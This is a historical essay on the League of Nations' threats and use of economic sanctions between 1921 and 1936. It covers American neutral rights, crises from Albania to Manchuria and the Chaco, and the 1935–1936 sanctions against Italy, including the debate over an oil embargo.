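On 5 January 1925 the British ambassador, Esme Howard, called on the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, to learn what he thought of the Geneva Protocol. Hughes's record of the meeting, the State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation* (1925), shows that he saw two dangers. The Protocol's members might combine against the United States, though he doubted that this would happen, or they might act against a country with which Americans traded. Howard said he had the second case in mind, since Britain might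 have to blockade some country and so come into conflict with American interests.

Hughes answered that his government had insisted on the rights of neutrals since its beginning and would keep doing so. He thought no administration could promise otherwise without a ratified treaty. Howard wondered whether Britain might sign the Protocol but reserve the right to consult non-members before applying sanctions. Hughes could see why Britain might want that, but he warned Britain not to suggest that the United States had agreed to anything. He also did not want his country to be blamed if the Protocol failed.

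London therefore had no assurance that the United States would tolerate a League blockade, and had reason to expect it would not. Chamberlain rejected the Protocol two months later. He complained in the Commons that its terms took no proper account of a naval power's position, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 24 March 1925 vol 182 cc309-13* (1925).

The problem persisted after the Protocol failed. In 1927 Britain and the United States failed to agree on naval limits at a conference in Geneva, and Lord Robert Cecil, who had done much to put blockade into the Covenant, decided to resign from the British government. That August, Robert Craigie of the Foreign Office expected naval competition with the United States to continue unless the two countries could eliminate "this 'blockade' difficulty" (quoted in *Belligerent versus Neutral Rights, August–December 1927*, 2009). By the following January,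 a British committee was studying belligerent rights. British policy-makers were now treating blockade, the League's strongest economic measure, as a source of trouble with the country they most wanted to keep friendly.

Some League members also defended neutral trade. In The Nation's account of Mulder's argument, Switzerland and the Netherlands sided with the United States in the 1920s against making blockade a generally accepted response to aggression.

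### Whether membership would have changed much

The reservations are the best reason to doubt that the League would have worked if seven more senators had voted for the treaty. Under them, Congress would have had to approve any use of force, and it could have given notice of withdrawal from the League by a concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass without needing the president's signature. After 1921 the United States, like every other member, could also have judged for itself whether a breach had occurred. A Congress that wanted to stay out of European disputes could therefore have done so lawfully.

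Senators at the time expected membership to count for more. William Borah of Idaho, a Republican who opposed the League with or without reservations, argued in November 1919 that the reservations would give no real protection. In his view, an American representative would sit on the Council and help decide what the League should do, leaving Congress only a "bare technical right to refuse", which it would not dare to use. Owen, who supported the League, thought Congress could be relied on to do its part. Both men were trying to persuade others, but they made the same prediction from opposite sides of the debate.

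They were probably too confident. Italy, France and Britain all sat on the Council, but membership did not make any of them eager to enforce the Covenant. Britain had reasons for caution unrelated to American ships. Hansard records that Chamberlain also told the Commons his experts thought Britain could not meet its obligations under the Protocol without larger forces. Strang finds that in 1935 British leaders wanted above all to avoid a war with Italy, and the French government wanted to keep its informal military alliance with Mussolini. American oil companies increased their shipments to Italy, but Strang gives the danger of an Italian attack and France's attachment to the alliance as separate reasons the League imposed no oil embargo.

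The French motive came partly from the American withdrawal. In June 1919 Wilson had also signed a promise to help France immediately if Germany attacked it without provocation, and Britain had made a linked promise. The State Department's *Status of the Treaties of the Conference* records that the Senate never considered the American agreement and that it did not come into force. France lost the guarantee it had wanted most, so it needed other partners more, including Italy.

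American membership would have made the clearest difference at sea. Hughes told Howard that only a ratified treaty could commit the United States against asserting its neutral rights, and the Covenant would have been such a treaty. Even if the United States had sent no ships and delayed its own embargo, it would have found it hard to defend its merchants' right to supply a state it had promised to boycott. The Royal Navy could then have planned a blockade with much less fear of the US Navy, although a British government determined to avoid war with Italy might still have decided against one.

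## The crises of 1921 to 1934

Britain threatened small states despite the risk of a clash with the US Navy. In 1921 it asked the League to prepare sanctions against Yugoslavia, and in 1925 the Council put similar pressure on Greece. Both countries withdrew their troops within days, before anyone had cut off trade. In 1923, however, Italy occupied a Greek island and left with the money it had demanded. After Japan began overrunning Manchuria in 1931, League members never threatened an embargo.

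### Yugoslavia in Albania, 1921

The League admitted Albania in December 1920, while its frontiers were still unsettled. Yugoslav troops held a line, dating from 1918, that ran inside the border the great powers had drawn for Albania in 1913. Albania complained to the Council in March 1921. The Council left the frontier to the Conference of Ambassadors, a body in Paris through which Britain, France, Italy and Japan settled details of the peace treaties. The ambassadors did not decide until 3 November, and by then a force was advancing through northern Albania. Yugoslavia blamed local rebels, but Temperley (1922), in *The second year of the League*, remarks that nobody explained how rebels had obtained artillery and aeroplanes.

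On 7 November the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, telegraphed the League's Secretary-General asking for a Council meeting to agree on "measures to be taken under Article 16" if Yugoslavia refused or was slow to meet its obligations. Britain acted on incomplete information. Dominion's *Situation in Albania* (1921) carried press reports that the Yugoslavs controlled nearly all of northern Albania, but on 9 November a minister told the Commons that he could not confirm they had reached the coast (Hansard, 1921).

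The telegram hurt Yugoslavia's finances before the Council met. Its currency fell, and it could not find lenders for a loan it was trying to raise in London. By the time the Council met on 16 November, nine days after the telegram, Yugoslavia had accepted the new frontier and begun to withdraw. Britain dropped its request, and the Council never voted on sanctions. Most of the pressure had come from lenders, who had to consider whether a blockade would stop Yugoslavia's repayments. The threat therefore cost Yugoslavia money at once without costing British exporters anything.

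Temperley credits the League's success to "purely moral force", which is hard to reconcile with his own account of the currency and the loan. Malešič (2014), in *Ekonomske sankcije Društva narodov*, more convincingly attributes it to the League's modest aim, its members' unity, and Yugoslavia's vulnerability as a new state. The ambassadors had also moved the border slightly in Yugoslavia's favour, so its government could retreat and still show a small gain.

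### Italy on Corfu, 1923

In August 1923 gunmen killed the Italian general Enrico Tellini and his party on Greek soil. Tellini had been marking out the Greek–Albanian border for the Conference of Ambassadors. Benito Mussolini, who had come to power the previous October, demanded 50 million lire and humiliating apologies from Greece, which accepted only some of his terms. On 31 August Italian warships bombarded the citadel of Corfu, where refugees were sheltering, and killed sixteen people. Italian troops then occupied the island.

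Greece appealed to the League the next day. The British foreign secretary, Lord Curzon, at first wanted to support the League in what he considered its first case of a small power appealing against a great one. But *The Relations between the Entente Powers and Greece, 1923-6* (Finney, 1993) shows that sanctions quickly lost support in London. The Treasury feared that applying Article 16 literally would mean "creating a state of war". The Admiralty was short of ships in the Mediterranean, and officials doubted that any sanctions would work without France and the United States.

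France had reasons to protect Italy. French troops had occupied Germany's Ruhr district that January over unpaid reparations, and France wanted Italian support there. It also feared that if the League judged Italy over Corfu, it might judge France over the Ruhr. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *From August 23 to September 23* (1923), Italy denied that the League had any right to intervene and insisted that the case belonged to the Conference of Ambassadors. Mussolini threatened to leave the League if it persisted in intervening.

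Lord Robert Cecil, now representing Britain at Geneva, looked for a way to get the Italians out. The Council passed a list of possible terms to the ambassadors, who adopted most of them on 7 September, and Greece accepted two days later. Mussolini still refused to leave until Greece had caught the killers. Curzon then authorised his ambassador to threaten a debate in the League Assembly, and on 13 September Italy agreed to go by the 27th.

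In return, the ambassadors agreed that Greece would pay the full 50 million lire unless an inquiry cleared it of negligence. Three of the four investigators thought the Greeks had done what they could to find the murderers, apart from some minor mistakes. The Italian member threatened to resign, so the investigators sent the ambassadors a vaguer report that mentioned negligence. As Century Ireland reports, Greece paid the whole sum.

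Italy gave up Corfu, which many diplomats had expected it to keep, and Curzon's threat of a public debate may have helped. But Italy had used force against a League member, kept the League from judging it, and collected the money it demanded. Sir Eric Drummond, the League's Secretary-General, thought the affair had badly weakened the League's moral authority.

### Greece in Bulgaria, 1925

Two years later Greece itself invaded Bulgaria. According to the Foundation of the Hellenic World's *The Greek-Bulgarian crisis of 1925*, the dictator Theodoros Pangalos ordered troops in after a border shooting killed a Greek captain and two soldiers. Greece had first demanded an apology and two million gold francs within 48 hours. According to EBSCO, more than a thousand soldiers crossed the border with artillery and aircraft on 23 October, and Bulgaria appealed to the League that day.

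Aristide Briand, the French foreign minister and acting president of the Council, telegraphed both governments at once to remind them of their obligations, and the Council met in Paris on 26 October. Greece offered to leave when the Bulgarians left Greek territory, but the Council wanted withdrawal without conditions. According to Papers Past's *League in Action*, both governments had 24 hours to confirm that they had ordered their troops home and 60 hours to report that the troops had gone. British, French and Italian military attachés travelled to the frontier to check.

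The Greek reply was late. On 28 October the Council discussed Article 16 in private, according to a cable from Paris in Press' *Greek Frontier* (1925). The correspondent understood that Britain, France, Italy and Spain had agreed to have their fleets ready for a blockade, but this is a reporter's account of a closed meeting. Greece's acceptance arrived during the meeting, and Greece may not have known how far the discussion had gone. The attachés reported that the last Greek troops had left by midnight, according to Papers Past's *Peace in the Balkans*, though Athens announced the end of the evacuation on 29 October.

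Greece was in a poor position to resist. It had lost a war with Turkey in 1922 and taken in more than a million refugees, whom it was settling with the help of a loan raised under League auspices. It also imported much of its grain by sea. The powers were on unusually good terms. They had agreed the Locarno treaties only ten days before the Council met, and Japan's delegate gave the spirit of Locarno much of the credit for the outcome. The League later made Greece pay Bulgaria £45,000. Greece had now paid both for the murders on its soil in 1923 and for invading Bulgaria in 1925. New Histories (2011), a student magazine, contrasts this with Italy's treatment.

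### Manchuria: the vote and the inquiry

On the night of 18 September 1931, officers of Japan's Kwantung Army set off a small explosion near Mukden, now Shenyang, damaging the Japanese-owned South Manchuria Railway that the army guarded. They blamed Chinese saboteurs and seized the city without permission from the cabinet in Tokyo. This weakened any threat the League might make, because the ministers who would receive it did not fully control the army.

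China appealed to the Council on 21 September under Article 11, which let Japan vote. On 30 September the Council, including Japan, unanimously passed a resolution noting Japan's promise to withdraw its troops to the railway zone once Japanese nationals were safe. The resolution set no date, and on 8 October Japanese aircraft bombed the city of Chinchow, far from Mukden. On 24 October thirteen Council members voted to ask Japan to complete its withdrawal by 16 November, but Japan's single vote against defeated the resolution. Japanese troops were still advancing when that date passed.

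Japan then suggested an inquiry, and the Council agreed on 10 December. Lord Lytton, a former British governor of Bengal, led a commission with American, French, German and Italian members. They travelled to East Asia by way of the United States, and the Kwantung Army continued its advance in Manchuria before they arrived.

| Date | The League | Japan and Manchuria |
|---|---|---|
| December 1931 – January 1932 | The Council agrees to an inquiry and appoints its members | Japanese troops take Chinchow |
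| 29 February 1932 | The commission reaches Tokyo | The next day, Japan's allies in Manchuria proclaim a new state, Manchukuo |
| April – June 1932 | The commission spends about six weeks in Manchuria | The Kwantung Army controls Manchukuo's government |
| September 1932 | The commission signs its report | Japan recognises Manchukuo |
| 2 October 1932 | The League publishes the report | |
| 24 February 1933 | The Assembly adopts its own report, based largely on Lytton's | Japanese troops invade the neighbouring province of Jehol |

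The inquiry worked as a way of finding facts. Lytton and his colleagues questioned officials on both sides and produced a unanimous report. They found that Japan's operations on the first night "cannot be regarded as measures of legitimate self-defence", and that Manchukuo had not come from a genuine independence movement. They also took Japan's grievances seriously, and proposed a self-governing Manchuria under Chinese sovereignty with protection for Japanese interests. The Assembly accepted their main findings by 42 votes to 1, with Siam abstaining. Japan's delegation walked out, and on 27 March 1933 Japan gave notice that it was leaving the League.

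But seventeen months had passed since the explosion. Members that had hesitated to press Japan while it was seizing Manchuria now had to decide whether to make it give up a territory it had already organised as a state.

### Why nobody tried sanctions on Japan

The League never formally found that Japan had gone to war in breach of the Covenant, so no member had to apply Article 16. Neither China nor Japan had declared war, and they kept up diplomatic relations throughout. E-International Relations' *The Manchurian and Abyssinian Crises and the Failure of Collective Security*, a student essay, cites the historian F. S. Northedge's point that the drafters had designed the Covenant for openly declared wars, not sudden, disguised attacks. This gave governments an excuse not to act, though they could have looked past the missing declaration if they had wanted to.

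Most League members did not want to impose sanctions on Japan over its invasion of Manchuria in 1931. Britain left the gold standard on the day China appealed to the League, and every large economy was losing trade to the Depression. A boycott would have achieved little without the United States, which bought roughly two-fifths of Japan's exports, chiefly silk. President Herbert Hoover opposed economic sanctions because he thought they might lead to war. A blockade would have been even harder, because Japan had the world's third-largest navy and was fighting close to home, while Britain had not finished its base at Singapore.

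On 7 January 1932, days after the fall of Chinchow, the American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, told China and Japan that the United States would not recognise any situation or agreement brought about in violation of the Pact of Paris, the 1928 treaty renouncing war. This policy required almost no sacrifice from the United States. The League Assembly adopted a similar principle that March. Non-recognition kept Japan's title to Manchuria in dispute but did not deprive the Kwantung Army of fuel, money or weapons, and Japan stayed in Manchuria until 1945.

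The student essay gives most weight to national interest because Britain moved quickly only when fighting reached Shanghai in January 1932 and endangered its businesses there. That seems right, and national interest explains more than the Depression does, since the powers were richer in 1923 and still did not threaten Italy with sanctions.

### The Chaco arms embargo

In February 1933 Britain tried a narrower measure and stopped licensing arms exports to both China and Japan. No other major exporter followed, and Britain gave up after two weeks. The embargo would in any case have hurt China, the victim, more than Japan, because Japan made its own weapons and China had to import many of the weapons it used.

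The war between Bolivia and Paraguay was a better test of whether governments could stop a war by controlling supplies. The two countries fought from 1932 to 1935 over the Chaco, a thinly settled lowland, and neither had an arms industry of any size. In May 1934 a League commission that had visited the region pointed out that both armies depended on imported weapons. That month Congress authorised President Franklin Roosevelt to ban American arms sales to both, and he did so the same day. About thirty governments eventually joined the embargo. Because it applied to both sides, they did not have to decide which was the aggressor.

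This time the United States took part in the arms embargo, but weapons still got through. The embargo began two years into the Chaco War, after both armies had built up stocks, and some governments let manufacturers complete old contracts. Landlocked Bolivia had a treaty right to bring goods through Chile. Argentina helped to supply Paraguay, which also captured large quantities of Bolivian equipment. American prosecutors charged the Curtiss-Wright company with conspiring to sell Bolivia fifteen machine guns.

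In November 1934 the Assembly proposed terms for a ceasefire. Bolivia accepted them, but Paraguay was winning and refused. A League committee then advised members to lift the embargo on Bolivia and keep it on Paraguay. In response, Paraguay gave notice in February 1935 that it would leave the League. The fighting stopped that June, after neighbouring states and the United States mediated between two exhausted armies. The embargo probably made the war harder to continue, but it took more than a year and did not persuade the stronger side to accept the League's terms.

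### Why two threats worked

| Offender | Pressure from League members | Position of the great powers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yugoslavia, 1921 | Britain formally proposed sanctions | Agreed on the frontier | Accepted it within 9 days |
| Italy, 1923 | Britain threatened a public debate | France protected Italy | Left after 27 days, with payment assured |
| Greece, 1925 | Deadlines, and reported plans for a blockade | United | Left 2 to 3 days after the Council's demand |
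| Japan, 1931–1933 | Requests, an inquiry and non-recognition | Disapproved, but would not act | Stayed |

Both states that gave way were small and needed foreign loans, but economic dependence does not fully explain which states gave way. Italy imported most of its coal, much of it from Britain, and Japan needed foreign cotton and oil as well as American buyers for its silk. Sanctions could have hurt either country if its main trading partners had joined in.

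Agreement among the great powers seems to have mattered more, and it was easier to reach against a small state. France had needed Italy in 1923, but none of the great powers needed Greece in 1925. A small state was also less able to retaliate, so the powers could threaten it without preparing for a serious war. Agreement also let them act quickly. Their disagreements had left Albania's frontier unsettled for months, but once the ambassadors settled it, Britain invoked Article 16 within four days.

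The League also asked less of the states that complied. Yugoslavia and Greece had to leave land they had held only briefly or had little hope of keeping, while Japan would have had to give up a conquest on which its army had staked its prestige.

Each of these differences would lead us to expect the same outcomes, so four cases cannot show how much each one mattered. The threats also may not have caused the two withdrawals. Greece had offered to leave on conditions before the Council set its deadlines, so the pressure may only have made it leave sooner and without bargaining. Yugoslavia received its frontier award in the same fortnight as the British threat, so the award may have influenced its decision to withdraw.

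At the time, the successes counted for more than the failures. Tocqueville 21's *Book Forum* (2022), discussing Mulder's history, notes that defeats such as Corfu did little to shake confidence in the economic weapon. But by the end of 1934, League members had only threatened to use Article 16. They had not yet learned how long an embargo would take to hurt a great power, or which governments would keep to it once their own exporters began to lose money.

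## The sanctions against Italy, 1935–1936

Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935. In response, some fifty League members cut off credit to Italy, stopped buying its goods and stopped selling it certain raw materials. These sanctions began on 18 November and lasted eight months. Italy lost much of its trade and more than two-fifths of its gold, but its army entered Addis Ababa, the Ethiopian capital, on 5 May 1936.

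Italy had seemed vulnerable to sanctions. In October 1935 London's Financial News, quoted in *Efficacy of Trade Ban*, pointed out that Italy imported all its oil, cotton and rubber and 95 percent of its coal. The newspaper thought Italy's gold and foreign credits would last 15 months, and that countries outside the sanctions could absorb less than a third of its exports.

Britain led the push for sanctions reluctantly. Smith's *Great Britain and the Abyssinian Crisis, 1935-1936* concludes from cabinet papers that the League would probably not have imposed them without Britain. In the Peace Ballot, an unofficial poll that ended in June 1935, about ten million Britons had supported economic measures against aggressors. Strang finds that ministers expected a crushing defeat in that autumn's general election if they did nothing. They also wanted to avoid war with Italy, so they needed sanctions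 that would satisfy voters without provoking Mussolini too far.

### The five proposals

The Co-ordination Committee, which League members had formed to coordinate their measures, adopted five proposals between 11 and 19 October. A smaller working group, the Committee of Eighteen, drafted additions and followed up on the results. The texts appear in the volume published by Canada's Secretary of State for External Affairs.

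Several governments had earlier stopped selling weapons to both sides, which hurt the victim more, as Britain's 1933 embargo on China and Japan had. Under Proposal I, members agreed to let Ethiopia buy weapons and to ban arms sales to Italy, including those under existing contracts. But Ethiopia had little money, and in December its delegate was still asking for help getting modern equipment.

Under Proposal II, members cut off loans, bank credit and share issues for the Italian government and for any person or company in Italian territory. Italy would have to pay for its imports from its foreign earnings or its reserves.

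To reduce those earnings, members banned all imports from Italy under Proposal III, except gold and silver. They later also exempted books, newspapers, maps and printed music. The ban covered existing contracts. Goods partly made in Italy could still enter if another country had added at least 25 percent of their value. Customs officers found this hard to judge, and a League committee of experts later said that a threshold of 50 percent would be easier to apply.

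The Committee of Eighteen also had to deal with clearing agreements, which let two countries settle their trade through special accounts without sending gold or foreign currency. An Italian importer could pay lire into such an account, and the foreign exporter was paid in his own currency with money that importers in his country owed for Italian goods. The committee told governments to stop accepting new lire payments from 18 November.

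Proposal IV covered exports to Italy. Its list included rubber, tin, aluminium, iron ore, scrap iron and several metals used to harden steel, such as nickel and tungsten. It also included horses, mules, donkeys and camels, which an army needed in the Ethiopian highlands. Members agreed to keep these goods from reaching Italy through third countries, and to watch for unusual increases in sales of the goods to possible middlemen.

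Proposal V was supposed to share out the losses from sanctions. Members promised to replace Italian goods with goods from other sanctioning states where they could, and to negotiate with any state that had lost sales in Italy. They also promised to consider buying less from League members that profited from the sanctions without joining them. The proposal did not create a compensation fund, and a government that lost its Italian market had no fixed claim on any other state.

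### Who took part

By the end of January 1936 the League had counted these replies:

| Proposal | Measure | Governments that accepted | Governments that reported it in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Ban on arms to Italy, none on arms to Ethiopia | 52 | 50 |
| II | Ban on loans and credit | 52 | 48 |
| III | Ban on imports from Italy | 50 | 44 |
| IV | Ban on exporting listed materials to Italy | 51 | 47 |
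| V | Mutual support | 46 | Not counted |

Participation was high, considering that each government decided for itself whether to join. Austria, Hungary and Albania, which had refused to join the finding against Italy, applied no sanctions, and neither did Paraguay. Switzerland applied the arms, credit and export measures but not the ban on importing Italian goods. Argentina and Uruguay had sent the import ban to their parliaments, and Venezuela was still considering both trade measures.

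The countries outside the League mattered more. Germany, which had left, had coal to sell, and the United States had oil.

### What Italy lost

Italy stopped publishing its trade figures, so the League reconstructed them from other countries' reports of their trade with Italy. *Economic Sanctions* quotes League figures showing that Italy's foreign trade was far above normal in November 1935, as the government rushed in supplies. Trade then fell to 79 percent of normal in December and 55 percent by February. In January Italy imported only 30 percent of its usual quantity of wheat and almost no wool.

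Britain gave up nearly all its trade with Italy. According to League figures in *Sanctions Policy*, it bought Italian goods worth 70,400 gold dollars in January 1936, down from 1,942,000 a year earlier. British sales to Italy fell almost as steeply, from 1,841,700 gold dollars in February 1935 to 82,100 in early 1936 (Poverty Bay Herald, *Effects of Sanctions*, 1936). On average, the sanctioning states' exports to Italy fell by 44 percent.

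Most of these exports were still legal. League members never banned coal sales to Italy, but the Evening Post's *Effect of Sanctions* (1936) records that British shipments fell from 420,373 tons in December 1934 to 19,098 tons in December 1935. Italians could no longer earn pounds by selling goods in Britain or borrow them in London, which probably had much of the effect of an embargo. Meanwhile, German exports to Italy were up by about half in December, and Austria's had roughly doubled.

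The fall in Italy's gold reserves is the best sign of the strain. *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia* puts the Italian central bank's reserves at 3.9 billion lire on 20 October 1935 and 2.2 billion by August 1936. The government banned publication of the figures. In December the queen led a campaign in which Italian women gave their gold wedding rings to the state. According to EBSCO, Mussolini used the sanctions to rally support for the war and blamed hardship on the countries that imposed them.

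At that rate, the remaining gold would have lasted about another year. Strang estimates that the boycott of Italian goods needed about a year to exhaust Italy's foreign currency and force it to abandon the campaign. So the measures could have worked if Ethiopia had held out until the end of 1936, as many governments expected. Baer (1973), in *Sanctions and Security*, finds that League members thought limited pressure would bring Italy to negotiate in time, but that Ethiopian resistance collapsed sooner than they had expected.

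Calabretta (2023) tried to measure the damage in a master's thesis, *Assessing the Impact of Economic Sanctions Imposed on Fascist Italy*. Calabretta compared changes in the Italian economy with changes in other countries over the same period, then with changes in a weighted mixture of countries chosen to resemble Italy before the sanctions. Both methods pointed to lower imports, exports and household consumption, and probably lower industrial production. Neither showed a clear effect on prices, unemployment or total output.

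These estimates cannot fully separate the effects of the sanctions from those of the war. Italy was sending men and materials to an invasion, and Mussolini was already restricting civilian demand. On 30 August 1935, before the fighting started, he halted the construction of new buildings to save imported materials. The government's own policies therefore caused some of the fall in Italian imports.

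### Oil, coal, iron and steel

The export list left out the goods Italy would have missed most. The committee's rule was to ban only materials that the participating states controlled, since Italy could buy anything else from outsiders. On 2 November the Spanish delegate, Cantos, complained that under this rule Spain had to stop selling iron ore to Italy while any country could still sell it steel.

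Coulondre, for France, admitted the logic but defended the list. If Italy could not import ore and scrap, it would have to buy finished steel at a much higher price, so the ban would still drain its reserves. This was a fair point about money, but it meant the sanctions would not keep steel from the Italian army.

At the same meeting Walter Riddell of Canada proposed adding oil, coal, iron and steel. The Committee of Eighteen adopted a version of his proposal as Proposal IVA on 6 November, but set no date. The embargo would begin once "the conditions necessary to render this extension effective have been realised", which in practice meant once states outside the League had agreed to help. A month later Canada's acting external affairs minister, Ernest Lapointe, announced that Riddell had expressed only a personal opinion.

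Two delegates saw a problem with announcing a sanction before members could apply it. Chile's delegate argued that countries outside the League would respond by selling more to Italy, and wanted the League to consult them first. Belgium's delegate warned that Italy still had foreign currency and would stock up while the members talked, so the embargo would have no effect when it came.

The Belgian was largely right about the stockpiling. League experts later estimated that Italy stored about 300,000 tons of oil during 1935. An Italian index of oil prices rose from 85.1 in June to 120.3 in November. Ristuccia, in *1935 Sanctions Against Italy*, attributes the rise to expectations of an embargo and adds that competition among American suppliers should soon have brought prices down again.

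The committee was to discuss oil again on 29 November, but put the meeting off until 12 December because the French prime minister, Pierre Laval, said he had urgent business in Paris. It then postponed the decision twice more that month. On 22 January it asked a new group of experts to study the question.

### Why Britain and France kept postponing

Part of Laval's urgent business was negotiating how much of Ethiopia to offer Italy. France counted on its informal alliance with Mussolini to keep Hitler out of Austria, and an oil embargo could have ended that alliance. But France would also have lost a possible defence against Germany if it gave up on the League, and Laval tried to avoid choosing between Italy and the League.

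The British government's greater fear was a war in the Mediterranean. The Royal Navy could probably have beaten the Italian fleet, but it would have done most of the fighting and might have lost ships it needed against Japan. Ministers could not be sure that France would join in promptly. Of the sanctions under discussion, an oil embargo seemed the most likely to make Mussolini attack.

It is uncertain how likely that was. In a note to Canada on 11 November, the Italian government called a ban on all Italian exports "a veritable act of hostility", yet it did not go to war when the ban took effect. It later denied having issued a statement that it would consider an oil embargo a hostile act. The denial does not settle what Mussolini would have done, because a government that wanted to frighten its opponents without committing itself might have behaved the same way.

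The British foreign secretary, Samuel Hoare, agreed a peace plan with Laval in Paris in early December. *Anglo-French Diplomacy, and the Initial Italo-Ethiopian Campaign of 1935-6* describes it as a way to make an oil sanction unnecessary. Under the Hoare–Laval plan, Italy would receive eastern Tigre in the north and a large part of the Ogaden in the south-east. It would also have exclusive economic rights across much of southern Ethiopia, which would stay under the emperor's nominal rule. Ethiopia would get a port on the Red Sea and a corridor of land to reach it.

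French newspapers published the terms on 9 December, before the two governments had formally presented them. The British public, which had just elected a government pledged to the League, was furious, and so were many Conservative members of parliament. Hoare resigned, and Anthony Eden, who had represented Britain at Geneva, replaced him. At the League Council on 18 December, Eden said that Britain would not press the plan without the consent of both parties and the League.

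Ethiopia's delegate, Wolde Mariam, asked the Council whether it should beg the state that had broken the Covenant to accept much of its victim's territory. He wanted the members to answer in public before Ethiopia replied to the Hoare–Laval plan. The plan was abandoned within days, but it had taken up the weeks when an oil embargo would have had the most time to work. Laval lost office on 22 January 1936.

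### American law and the "moral embargo"

Members also had reason to wait because nobody knew what the United States would do. Congress had passed a Neutrality Act in August 1935 to keep the country out of foreign wars. The law banned exports of arms, ammunition and implements of war to both sides once the president recognised that a war existed. President Roosevelt applied it on 5 October, two days after the invasion and before the League had adopted any sanction.

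The act gave Roosevelt no power to ban oil exports, so his secretary of state, Cordell Hull, publicly discouraged the trade. On 15 November Hull said that exports of oil, copper, lorries, tractors and scrap metal for use in the war were rising, and that this trade was contrary to the government's policy. His appeal, known as a "moral embargo", had no penalties, so a company that ignored it risked only bad publicity.

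Strang finds that American oil shipments to Italy rose fivefold. Ristuccia quotes the economist Charles Kindleberger, who later wrote that the larger companies complied but small firms hired tankers and took over their business. Ristuccia doubts this account because Kindleberger gave no source and wrongly believed that the League had imposed an oil embargo. Felice Guarneri, who managed Italy's foreign trade, recalled that all the large oil companies in the country had promised to keep supplying it on normal terms even if the League acted. Both accounts date from long after the events, but if either is right, Italy would have kept receiving oil.

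In January 1936 Roosevelt's administration supported a bill that would have let the president limit exports of war materials to peacetime levels. Congress would not pass it, and at the end of February extended the 1935 act instead, adding a ban on loans to countries at war. Senators who wanted strict neutrality opposed letting the president choose sides, and exporters did not want to lose the trade.

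### Three months of oil and seven months of war

The League's oil experts met from 3 to 12 February 1936. They came from eleven countries, including Britain, France and most of the large oil exporters in the League. Their report, which appears in the volume by Canada's Secretary of State for External Affairs, started from how much oil Italy had and how fast it was using it.

Italy consumed about 3.5 million tons of petroleum products in 1935, or nearly 300,000 tons a month. It had 700,000 to 800,000 tons in storage at the end of the year and perhaps another 50,000 by the end of January. This was enough for two and a half to three months, and cargoes already at sea would add half a month. The experts therefore concluded that even an embargo by every supplier would take three to three and a half months to become fully effective.

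They then considered what would happen if only League members took part. The United States had provided just 6.6 percent of Italy's oil between 1931 and 1934, but could export far more than Italy needed. A lack of ships would not have prevented this, because Italy's own tankers could carry about half its needs from the Gulf of Mexico, and American and German owners had enough tankers to carry the rest. An embargo by League members alone would therefore only make oil more expensive and harder for Italy to get. It would be effective if the United States also limited its exports to Italy to their normal level before 1935.

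The table shows the experts' delay alongside the course of the war for four dates on which the League might have begun an oil embargo.

| Start of embargo | What happened on that date | Full effect after 3 to 3½ months | The war by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 1935 | The other sanctions began | Mid-February to early March 1936 | Italy was winning the main battles in the north |
| 12 December 1935 | The committee postponed its decision | Mid- to late March | The last large Ethiopian army was about to fight at Maychew |
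| 12 February 1936 | The experts reported | Mid- to late May | Addis Ababa had fallen |
| 2 March 1936 | Eden proposed an oil embargo | Early to mid-June | Addis Ababa had fallen |

The first two rows may be slightly pessimistic, because Italy's stocks were probably smaller in the autumn. But "fully effective" referred to the whole country's oil supply, and the experts put consumption in the war zone at only 20,000 to 30,000 tons a month, less than a tenth of the Italian total. If Mussolini had reserved all 700,000 tons in storage for the campaign, they would have lasted nearly two years. The real margin was narrower, because not all of that oil was the petrol that lorries and aircraft used. Even so, factories and civilian transport would have run short long before the army did.

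An embargo could therefore have stopped the invasion only by doing so much damage in Italy, or frightening Mussolini so badly, that he gave up a war his army could still fight. This might have happened, but it differs from the common claim that Italian tanks would have run out of fuel.

### Ristuccia's two answers

Ristuccia tried to calculate what would have happened if the League had included coal and oil in the sanctions from 18 November 1935 until they ended in mid-1936. The coal calculation compares supply and demand, using trade statistics, railway records and an industrial census from 1937–1938.

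Italy would have needed about 11 million tonnes of coal in those eight months. It could have found 8.6 million without League suppliers: 4.7 million from Germany, 2.9 million from the state railways' stocks and about 1 million from its own mines. This would have left a shortage of 2.4 million tonnes, or 22 percent of its needs. If the government had cut heating and other non-industrial use by a third, the shortage would have fallen to 0.9 million. A 15 percent cut in textiles, construction and building materials would have saved another 0.3 million.

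A coal embargo would have left Italians colder and poorer, but Ristuccia concludes that industry would have survived. This depends on Germany continuing to deliver coal, because it provided more than half of the remaining supply. The conclusion otherwise seems fairly secure, because Ristuccia counted only the railways' coal stocks and ignored those held by factories, which Guarneri remembered as sufficient for about six months.

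The working paper's analysis of oil covered only crude. Ristuccia used monthly data from 1930 to 1935 to estimate how Italy's demand for crude changed with industrial output, wages, prices and the stock of machinery. He then projected this demand through June 1936 and compared it with what the United States might have delivered, assuming that Italy relied on its stocks until March.

The effect of holding American oil exports to a "normal" level would have depended on how that level was defined. The highest monthly delivery before the war was about 11,400 tonnes, in August 1934. With that much crude each month, Italy would have met 72 percent of its needs from March to June, and its industrial production would have fallen by 28 percent. If its government had also doubled the price of oil relative to labour, production would have stayed close to its usual level. But the average monthly delivery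 before the war was only about 2,000 tonnes. If the United States had kept to that average, industrial production would have fallen by 80 percent.

The working paper therefore concludes that a League embargo on crude would have failed without firm American support. But its monthly projections are erratic, with demand falling from 31,656 tonnes in May 1936 to zero in June, which would not happen in a real economy. Crude was also a small share of the petroleum involved. Italy had few refineries and imported only about 220,000 tonnes of crude in 1935, compared with the League experts' estimate of 3.8 million tons for petroleum products of all kinds.

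Ristuccia's published article, *The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* (2000), reaches a more favourable result by including fuel oil and the heavy residues that refineries processed further. It finds that Italy was vulnerable to this wider embargo, and that the League could have succeeded with only limited American help, which meant keeping US exports of each product at peacetime levels. The result for coal did not change.

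The published version deserves more weight because it covers the fuels that Italy mostly used. The two versions differ because the United States had provided about a fifth of Italy's crude but less than a tenth of its fuel oil, so holding American sales at their old level would have left a much larger gap in fuel oil. Both versions still require American restraint, which Roosevelt could request but not enforce. Ristuccia believes that Britain and France could have won American cooperation if they had been firmer, but presents this as a personal opinion.

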